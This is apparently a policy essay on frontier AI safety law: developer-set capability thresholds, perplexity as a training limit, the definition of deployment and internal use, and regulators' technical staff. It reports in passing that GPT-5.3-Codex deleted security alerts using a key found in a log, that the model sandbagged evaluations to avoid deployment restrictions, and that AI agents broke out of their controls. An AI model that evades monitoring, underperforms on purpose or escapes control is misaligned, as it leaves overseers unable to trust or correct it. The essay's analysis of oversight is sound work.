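
OpenAI calls passing all three benchmarks "necessary but not sufficient" for the rating, so its Safety Advisory Group and its leadership review the results along with other evidence. OpenAI was not certain that this model had reached "High", but applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule that out. A company that only wanted to avoid duties would not have applied them.

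Irregular, an outside security company, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86 per cent of the company's network attack simulations but none of the challenges in a benchmark that tests planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. A regulator that relied on the benchmark alone might have rated the model below "High".

The choice of human baseline matters as much as the choice of test. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, 19 scientists with doctorates answered questions about faulty laboratory procedures. The median scientist scored 42 per cent, and the group's consensus answers scored 54. A model that scored 48 would beat the median scientist but not the consensus. All the models OpenAI tested scored below both, yet they all beat the median expert on a separate set of virology questions, where that expert scored 22 per cent. Either result could support a headline about whether AI matches experts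 in the laboratory.

Developers can even choose how to score refusals. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses the other 30. It scores 50 per cent if refusals count as failures, but 80 per cent if they count as successes. OpenAI uses the second method when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

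### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

OpenAI's framework bars the release of a "high" model without safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported when GPT-5.3-Codex came out. OpenAI had safeguards against misuse, including monitoring and identity checks for some users. Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had left out a second set, meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. If the framework required those safeguards, releasing the model without them may have broken SB 53.

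Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, sets out both readings of the framework:

| Reading | When the second set of safeguards is required | Did GPT-5.3-Codex qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | When a model has high cybersecurity capability | Yes, because OpenAI treated it as "High" |
| OpenAI | When that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods | No, according to OpenAI's own assessment |

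OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. Encode's Nathan Calvin replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that, even if they were, OpenAI should have fixed the wording before the release. This is the critics' best point, because SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework, so OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition in advance.

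Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it remains unclear whether the model had long-range autonomy. Based on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated such autonomy, but it also said it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. In the system card, OpenAI describes the Cyber Range results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". A model can improve and still fall short of a threshold, but outsiders had no way to tell how far short this one fell.

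OpenAI also applied the safeguards when it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking ability, but not when it couldn't measure autonomy definitively. It can point to a real difference between the two cases, since the hacking tests came out positive and the substitute tests for autonomy came out negative. But OpenAI both wrote the framework and decided how much doubt was acceptable.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. If a case reached court, a judge would have to interpret a safety framework that the defendant wrote. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't require them to read safety frameworks that way. Without such a rule, a developer takes less legal risk by making a vague promise than by making a precise one.

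### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring every developer's models on one scale. The measure, perplexity, describes how well a model predicts text after pre-training, before any reinforcement learning. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

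log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, which researchers also call "pretraining loss". Lower values of both are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

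On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

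A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a training compute threshold because it would reflect gains in training efficiency. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train can improve its model without using more compute, but the model's perplexity will usually fall.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises pretraining loss as a research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but argues that it has three drawbacks as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the technology desk of a Chinese news site, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give his comparison of four older OpenAI models:

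| Model | Pretraining loss | General capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | About the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower, so better at prediction | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable. OpenAI's own data support this objection to loss limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training.

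In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among models whose parameters are public, reasoning models with the same perplexity still gained capability about half as fast as the best models did, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

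Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure by changing their training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. A model that could never produce the letter Z would assign a probability of zero to any token containing it, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, however capable it was. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but would have to read the company's training code and data to find subtler ones. Even then, the auditor might not be able to tell whether an unusual training method was meant to game the measure or had a legitimate purpose.

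Companies could also get different scores without trying to cheat. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the logarithms add up to 900 for both. One divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.75. The other uses 1,500 tokens and scores 0.60. If the limit were 0.7, only the second would cross it. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but an official would have to know about the problem to require the change.

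The third objection is that a rule limiting only pre-training would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

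Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress made after pre-training. He had also proposed using "other measurements", so Kaplan's first objection applies more to perplexity alone than to the full proposal. Larsen and colleagues share many of Kaplan's concerns but would still welcome a limit if a reasonable third party enforced it. They think such a party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data.

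Where the limit is set would matter a great deal, and developers know best where their next models will fall. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, models would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below today's best model, but at the new rate they would take less than four months. An official could not have done this calculation before OpenAI published its scores.

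The exchange also shows that rivalry between developers can be useful. Each company released figures it had kept private, and one explained how the other's measure could fail. Neither proposal has become law, but if a legislature had adopted perplexity on OpenAI's advice alone, its rule might have missed half of the progress it was meant to control.

### The case for letting developers write thresholds

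Legislators have good reasons not to write the tests themselves. In the Carnegie report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting too long may leave the public exposed. Requiring developers to write down their thresholds and publish evidence is meant to show legislators what a better rule would look like. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues for starting with transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

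OpenAI's cybersecurity tests show how quickly a fixed list would have become outdated. The company used to report results on hacking puzzles at high-school, college and professional level, but now reports only the professional ones. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor on those puzzles but solved 50% more scenarios on the Cyber Range test. If a law passed in 2025 had named the puzzles as its test, regulators would have seen no change. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical", the level above "High", according to the company's *Cybersecurity checks*.

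Developers also have the test results. An official setting a pass mark for Cyber Range would need to know how earlier models performed, which scenarios had faults and how often a model succeeded by an unintended route. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded that way twice, once by finding a key in a log and using it to delete the alerts it had set off. OpenAI noticed because its staff read the records of the runs.

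These arguments justify asking a developer for a first draft, but they are weaker grounds for letting that developer change its threshold or decide alone whether a model has crossed it. Like a bank that estimates its own risk, a developer saves money when its estimate is low. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after its AI agents had broken out of their controls. The revision may well make the rules stricter, but SB 53 would also allow looser rules if the company published and explained them.

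Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is hard to apply here because its first step requires an agreed public-interest version of a capability threshold to compare these definitions with, and there is none. Developers' influence on the definitions needs no proof, since the law gives developers the job of writing them.

### What an outsider can check

| Part of the definition | What an outsider can check |
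|---|---|
| The wording of the threshold | Nearly all of it, because developers must publish their frameworks |
| The likelihood of a catastrophe | The developer's reasoning, if published, but not the estimate itself |
| Comparison with the most advanced models | Released models only |
| A score on a public test | Much of it, by running the test again, though safeguards may block some answers |
| A score on an in-house test | Only what the developer discloses |
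| The final judgement | Usually a summary of the reasons |
| Perplexity | Very little without the model as it was before later training, and the test data |

The wording of OpenAI's framework is the easiest part to check, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began with people who had read it. They could not examine OpenAI's evidence on autonomy in the same way. OpenAI also published only a summary of its internal report on cybersecurity safeguards, partly because the full version could help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold the report from the public, but not from a government office with secure systems.

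Perplexity has a simple formula, but it would be hard to verify. Cotra and Denain explain that OpenAI measured its 13 models on code from its private codebase. Using private code makes it less likely that a model saw the answers in training, but it also prevents anyone else from repeating the measurement. A public body could keep its own secret test set, but it would still need access to each model before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely give outsiders.

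Better access would not remove every doubt, because a model may deliberately do badly on a test. Apollo Research evaluated GPT-5.3-Codex before its release and found that the model sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model's written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. An evaluator who saw only the final scores could have mistaken the low results for a lack of ability.

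## What counts as a deployment

Most duties in AI safety law begin with an event, such as a model going on sale or reaching its first customer. The choice of event matters a great deal when a company uses a model in-house for a year before releasing it, or never releases it, but hardly matters when the company releases the model as soon as it is trained.

### The verbs

The EU AI Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained set of parameters, from an AI system, which is a model plus the software that lets people use it or lets it act. A chat window and permission to run code are both parts of a system. The Act refers to "placing on the market" and "putting into service" for systems, but only to "placing on the market" for models.

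| Law | Verb | What it means | In-house use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models and systems | "Placing on the market" | First supply on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | Disputed |
| EU AI Act, systems only | "Putting into service" | First supply to a user, or for the provider's "own use in the Union" | Apparently included |
| California SB 53 | "Deploy" | Making a model available to a third party, unless mainly to develop or evaluate it | Excluded, but separate duties apply |
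| New York RAISE Act | "Deploy" | Same as California | Excluded, but separate duties apply |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | "Deploy" | Almost the same as California | Excluded, but separate duties would apply |

New York's original definition was broader. In the bill that members of the New York State Assembly introduced in March 2025, "deploy" meant "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to others, so a company would have deployed a model on the first day its staff used it. The final version, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's wording. California's text replaced much of the original bill during the governor's negotiations with lawmakers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

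The narrower verb suits developers, but this is weak evidence that developers asked for it, since the negotiators were copying most of another state's law. The copied text also imposes separate duties on in-house use, so New York's law still addresses it.

### One model from training to release

Suppose that a company large enough to meet every size test uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model in 2027. It operates partly in New York and plans to sell the model in Europe. For the table, suppose also that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced and that its grace periods are over.

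| Stage | EU AI Act | California and New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training finished | Company has already notified the Commission and is assessing risks | Safety framework and incident reporting apply; New York also requires a company filing | Similar, with a federal filing and a yearly audit |
| Staff use the model | Disputed | Confidential summaries of risk assessments | Confidential summaries, and outside assessors review in-house use |
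| Trusted testers try it | Depends on whether the supply is commercial | No release report if the purpose is mainly evaluation | Same |
| Paid preview | Model is on the market, so documentation is due | Public release report due | Same |
| General release | No new trigger | No new report unless the model has changed substantially | Same |

The EU's duties start earliest. The European Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run and expects the company to estimate the total compute before that run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. But these duties apply to a model's "provider", which the Act defines as a company that develops a model and places it on the market, so it is unclear whether they bind a company that intends to keep its model to itself.

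The last row of the table is nearly empty because general release has no special status in any of these laws. A company that sells access to a model has already deployed it, even if it calls the product a preview. The FRONTIER Act makes one allowance for restricted releases. If customers must keep a deployment confidential for security reasons, the developer can delay publishing its report, as long as the government gets a copy by the time the deployment begins.

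### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Before these laws took effect, companies decided for themselves which releases needed safety documentation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025. Developers and paying subscribers got access first, and free users got it within days. Google had not published a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests.

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the company had already tested the model for safety. Doshi described an experimental release as a limited way to collect feedback before a full launch, and said Google would publish the model card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release.

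Critics replied that the public was already using the model. Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained that the model card was sparse and late. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a pledge it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The signatories asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

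Google's explanation has some merit, because developers do learn from early users and a model card written at launch may soon be out of date. But the risk of misuse depends on who can use the model, and the "experimental" label did not reduce the number of people who could. The label also let Google alone decide when to publish the safety documentation.

SB 53 would probably have required a report on the first day if Google used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. Google has not disclosed how many it used. Its best argument against reporting would have been that the model fell under the exception for models that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate them. The statute doesn't specify whose purpose counts. A subscriber who has the model write emails is not evaluating it, but Google could say that it released the model to learn from how people used it. A court would probably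 reject that argument for a product open to the general public. For a preview with 200 business customers, the developer's own account of its purpose might be the main evidence.

### Models that stay inside the company

Companies have always used models before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). But companies now give their models much more to do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI had generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. It also cites OpenAI's goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

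The in-house version of a model can be riskier than the one on sale. Researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, designed to comply with any request. Companies may also let a model do things on their servers that a public chatbot can't, such as change their code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

Some models may never be released outside the company that builds them. Kwon and Casper argue that competition gives developers a strong incentive to keep their most capable systems for in-house work that is too valuable or too risky to expose to outsiders. A model kept in-house can still damage the systems it has access to or escape the company's control.

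Some laws require a public report only when a company releases a model. If the company judges a model too dangerous to sell and keeps it for research, it never has to publish the report it must publish for the weaker models it releases. In California, the state would get confidential summaries, but the public might not learn that the model existed.

The definition of a reportable incident further limits what developers must report. While SB 53 was before the legislature, amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. If an in-house agent copied itself to an outside server and engineers shut it down the next day, before anyone was hurt, the US House of Representatives bill would require a report within 72 hours, because it counts any loss of control. California and New York count a loss of control only if it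 causes death or injury, but they would still require a report if the agent had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In August 2026 Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill already goes further than the state laws on internal use. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

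### Does the EU Act cover in-house use?

The EU AI Act never mentions internal deployment by name, and Pistillo, who works for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, calls its coverage an open question. He examines four phrases that might bring in-house use within the Act:

| Words in the Act | How they could cover in-house use | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A provider "putting into service" an AI system | The definition includes the provider's "own use in the Union" | It applies to systems, while the duties on systemic risk apply to models |
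| A provider "placing on the market" a model or system | A "commercial activity" could include using it in one's own business | It strains the ordinary meaning and leaves little difference between the two verbs |
| A "deployer" of a system located in the EU | A deployer is anyone who uses a system under its own authority, which could include a developer's European office | It doesn't reach staff outside the EU |
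| A system's output "used in the Union" | A model running in California could send research results to staff in Dublin | Officials would have to know where the results went |

The difficulty in the first row is serious because a system can fall under the Act without triggering the safety duties for its model. Pistillo's answer relies on recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles. Under the recital, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A coding agent for staff is a system that the company has put into service for its own use, so the company would owe the same duties for the model inside it as for one on sale.

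But the same recital exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines accordingly treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo cites this passage as support for broad coverage, but he quotes only the words about internal processes and omits the conditions that narrow them.

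The test is clear in simple cases. A model that screens every request to a public chatbot is probably essential to that service. A model that ranks job applicants in Paris affects their rights. A model that summarises staff meetings probably meets neither condition.

AI research is the hard case. If an in-house model designs experiments for the next model the company will sell, that work may be essential to a product. The company could reply that its engineers would have built the next model without this help, only more slowly. That reply would be weak if the in-house model had written 90 per cent of the code, but officials would need the company's records to know how much it wrote.

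Two other provisions favour exclusion. One exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo reads both narrowly. In his view, the first covers only systems built and used only for scientific research, so a general assistant that also drafts contracts would not qualify, and the second stops applying once staff start using the system.

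This reading fits the provisions together well, but it depends heavily on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, not to override them, and the article on scope mentions only "placing on the market" for models. A company could argue that legislators chose different verbs for models and systems on purpose, and that a model built solely to automate AI research falls within the research exemption. If that is right, the Act covers an assistant that drafts contracts but not the use that worries safety researchers most.

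Kwon and Casper also read the research exemption as narrow, but they are less confident that covering in-house models would achieve much. Under the EU's code of practice, a company owes a detailed report on a model when the model goes on the market. For in-house models, officials would mainly have the company's general safety framework. The company also decides when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment, and in-house models can change continuously because no customer needs a stable version.

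### What the company has to report

When a company releases a model publicly, customers describe what it does, researchers test it, and competitors look for faults. In-house use produces no such evidence, so officials depend on the company to tell them that a model exists and what it is doing. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, because officials need information to oversee in-house use and would need oversight to get that information.

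The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would have had officials test models for scheming and loss of control. It would also have let officials request code, data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper found that its enforcement applied only to models released outside the company that developed them, and that officials would have to know which companies to ask.

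New York requires large developers to submit a filing even for in-house models, which partly solves the problem by identifying the companies. The filing lists the company's owners, offices and contacts, but the statute does not require it to list models. The law also covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it may not cover a model kept entirely within a Californian data centre.

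All three American texts require a confidential summary of risk assessments on in-house use, but none specifies what an assessment must contain. This leaves developers discretion over how much they assess, and therefore how much they have to report. New York and the federal bill are somewhat stricter than California about timing, because they require the government's agreement to any schedule other than every three months.

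The word "extensively" leaves another gap. In California and New York, a safety framework has to describe how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Suppose one company has 4,000 employees who each ask a model a few questions a week, while another has 20 researchers who run thousands of copies day and night to design its successor. The second company has far fewer users but probably creates far more risk. Either company could argue that its use was not extensive, and only that company would have the usage logs. The FRONTIER Act omits the word and requires a review before any in-house use.

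California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to the text from AGORA, but no such review is scheduled for "deploy". For the three definitions it reviews, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, a test on which the word "extensively" would do badly.

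There is no good public evidence that developers asked for any of these gaps. The gaps may come from product law, which usually regulates goods when someone sells them. But only developers can easily show that the gaps matter, and a company that did so would be asking for more regulation of itself.

### The objection from ordinary research

The main argument against regulating in-house use is that all AI research involves it. Engineers run a model hundreds of times before they finish training it, and safety teams have to use a model to find out whether it is dangerous. If the law required a full risk assessment before anyone inside the company could run the model, safety teams could not collect the evidence for that assessment. A developer might also produce dozens of experimental versions in a month and discard nearly all of them, and paperwork for each would slow safety research as much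 as other research.

Legislators have made allowances for research and testing. The EU AI Act has research exemptions, New York exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, and the American definitions of "deploy" leave room for outside testing.

The objection is strong against a rule that covers every run of every model, but much weaker against the existing duties, which apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a very large model. The fuller duties also have a revenue test. Filing a confidential summary every three months does not stop anyone from running an experiment. Other industries also accept oversight before a product goes on sale. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed plans before they begin a trial.

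A law can also distinguish between testing a model and relying on it. Pistillo interprets the EU AI Act in roughly this way, with development work falling outside the Act until the company puts the system into service for its staff. Engineers are testing a new model when they give it 500 old programming problems and mark the answers, but they are relying on it if they let it rewrite the software that will train its successor, even if they call both activities research.

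That line is hardest to draw at an AI company, because research is its business and a single run can be both a test and useful work. A definition based on what the model is allowed to do would be easier to apply. For example, duties could begin when a company lets a model change its main codebase, start training runs without approval or give instructions to other AI systems. This rule would exclude the 500 programming problems and probably cover the 20 researchers with thousands of copies. Legislators would need to know which permissions companies grant, and at present they would have to ask the companies.

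## Technical staff who work for the government

An official who has to ask a developer what its in-house models are allowed to do has little choice but to believe the answer. A government engineer would know that companies usually keep records of these permissions, and could ask to see them.

Suppose a developer tells a ministry that it can't count the computation used to generate its synthetic data because nobody tracks it. A lawyer can accept this or ask another developer, which has the same interest. An engineer knows that companies schedule the jobs on their chips and normally log how long each one ran. She can request a month of logs, estimate the total and check whether the objection is valid. It may be, if the same job produced data for several models. In that case she can draft a rule for dividing the computation among them, instead of waiting for the company to suggest an exemption.

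Without technical staff of their own, officials mostly learn what companies choose to tell them. IFP, a think tank that has estimated the cost of a larger US testing body, describes briefings for American policymakers as infrequent and "high-level and sanitized". Government staff can be useful without knowing as much as the developers. In the earlier model of a biased adviser, staff who knew only which half of the range contained the right answer did better alone than uninformed staff with the best advice.

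### When public engineers contradict a company

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official laboratory tests for nitrogen oxides. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two of them on ordinary roads and measured emissions many times the legal limit. Engineers at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution agency, asked the company to explain. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. The engineers tested updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. Regulators refused to approve the next year's diesels, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected official tests and reduced emissions during them.

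The engineers' skill was enough only because they also had a laboratory, cars that anyone could buy, and the power to keep new cars off the market, and because university researchers had given them the first clue.

The UK's AI Security Institute has technical skill and some access to developers' models, but it lacks regulatory power. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's testers took about six hours to break through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and get hacking tips from it. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports them to the companies, which try to fix them. This work shows that government staff can prove a developer's safeguards are weaker than intended, but it has not changed any law's scope definition, and the UK has no comparable AI law to change.

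Staff at the EU's AI Office wrote the April 2025 working paper, with thresholds they chose themselves, before asking companies to comment. Developers therefore had to argue against official wording instead of supplying the first draft. The Commission still raised the main threshold tenfold, for fairly sound reasons.

Independent experts may also want a law to cover fewer companies. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the stricter duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might soon no longer match that intention. Some smaller developers would benefit if the Commission raised the threshold, but the drafters had a sound reason for their warning, since the Act aims those duties at the most advanced models.

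### What governments had by late 2026

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 145, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in compliance | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | Probably fewer than 70 |
| Money | €46.5 million initially | £360 million in total | About $15 million a year |
| Technical pay | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (2025) | Up to £145,000, excluding senior leaders | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale |
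| Legal powers | Can demand information, fine companies and have models withdrawn | None | None |
| Access to models | Compulsory since August 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The EU office has by far the strongest powers. In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies to offer access. OpenAI had said it intended to open GPT-5.5 to the Commission, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to do the same for its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Since August the Commission has been able to require access. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, lets it set a deadline and minimum technical standards, including how many requests the evaluators can send in a given time. A test with 20,000 automated prompts would take 100 days at a limit of 200 a day, and by then the company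 might have released a newer model.

Article 92 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, also lets the AI Office appoint outside experts, including members of its scientific panel, to carry out an evaluation, and lets the panel trigger one by sending a formal alert. But the European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its first tool of choice and treats the formal powers as a fallback.

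The EU AI Office is small for its workload. Its safety and compliance teams have 72 people in total, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, which would bring the two teams to 110 if they received every post. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

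Britain has spent more on staff. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, while the EU office can recruit only EU citizens. The institute's £360 million presumably covers several years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's funding at almost six times that of the US centre, which would give the institute roughly £67 million a year.

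The US centre, usually known as CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Companies don't have to work with it, but those that do often provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, NIST (2026) reports. Evaluators can then measure what these models can do without first getting past their refusals.

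Good access has not given CAISI much say. When the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the centre seems to have tested the model in question only days earlier. Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision because senior White House figures and cabinet members were competing to make it. The White House also removed the centre's leader, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At the end of September, none of the six teams listed on NIST's *Careers at CAISI* was hiring.

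NIST planned to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. IFP estimates that $26 million would pay for basic evaluations and $84 million for everything the administration has asked the centre to do.

### The new state offices

In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the attorney general can sue. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer directly. The state's justice department expected to need eight new staff for all its duties under that version, at about $2 million a year including consultants. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) lists the staff as attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The department did not plan to employ an AI researcher, though it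 might have hired one as a consultant.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Two months later, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The agencies will have to define what the switch must turn off. It could be the public service, the copies that the developer's own staff use, or a version that thousands of people have already downloaded. Turning off downloaded copies may be impossible, and an official who doesn't know that could write a rule that developers can't follow.

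New York put its office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will be able to write binding rules, so its staff could have more influence over definitions than anyone at CAISI. The department has written technical rules before, including a 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, but it hasn't had to judge how a developer counts training compute.

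### Do better-staffed legislatures copy less?

Legislatures write most of the definitions that these offices later apply. Political scientists have studied, mostly by comparing US states, whether legislators with more help rely less on outside drafts. California's legislators work nearly full time and have a large professional staff, while New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, studied the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies together with mostly conservative state legislators and supplies ready-made bills. Using two datasets of ALEC's model bills, he found that legislators relied on them more where they had less time and fewer staff, especially if they already sympathised with business. Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray (2019), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, measured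 how much wording state laws shared as policies spread across the country, and found that legislatures with fewer resources copied more from other states' laws.

States with small legislatures also differ from California in wealth, population and politics, and statistical controls can account for only some of the effects of those differences. Still, the two studies examine different kinds of copying and find an effect in the same direction, which makes it more likely that resources matter.

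The AI laws fit the pattern badly. New York also has one of the best-resourced legislatures in the country, yet it replaced much of its RAISE Act with text from California's SB 53 during negotiations with the governor. The sponsors of SB 53 were the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In California, a bill's sponsor is the group that promotes it and often helps write it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet opposed the bill.

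So legislators with good staffing still used other people's drafts, though the staffing may have helped them choose between drafts and change the one they picked. The studies measure legislative resources in general, so we can't infer from them what a few AI engineers would add to an office that already has plenty of lawyers.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress once had its own technical staff. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because members were tired of depending on the executive branch for advice about projects such as a supersonic airliner. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. By the 1990s it had around 200 people and cost a little over $20 million a year. It produced about 750 studies in all.

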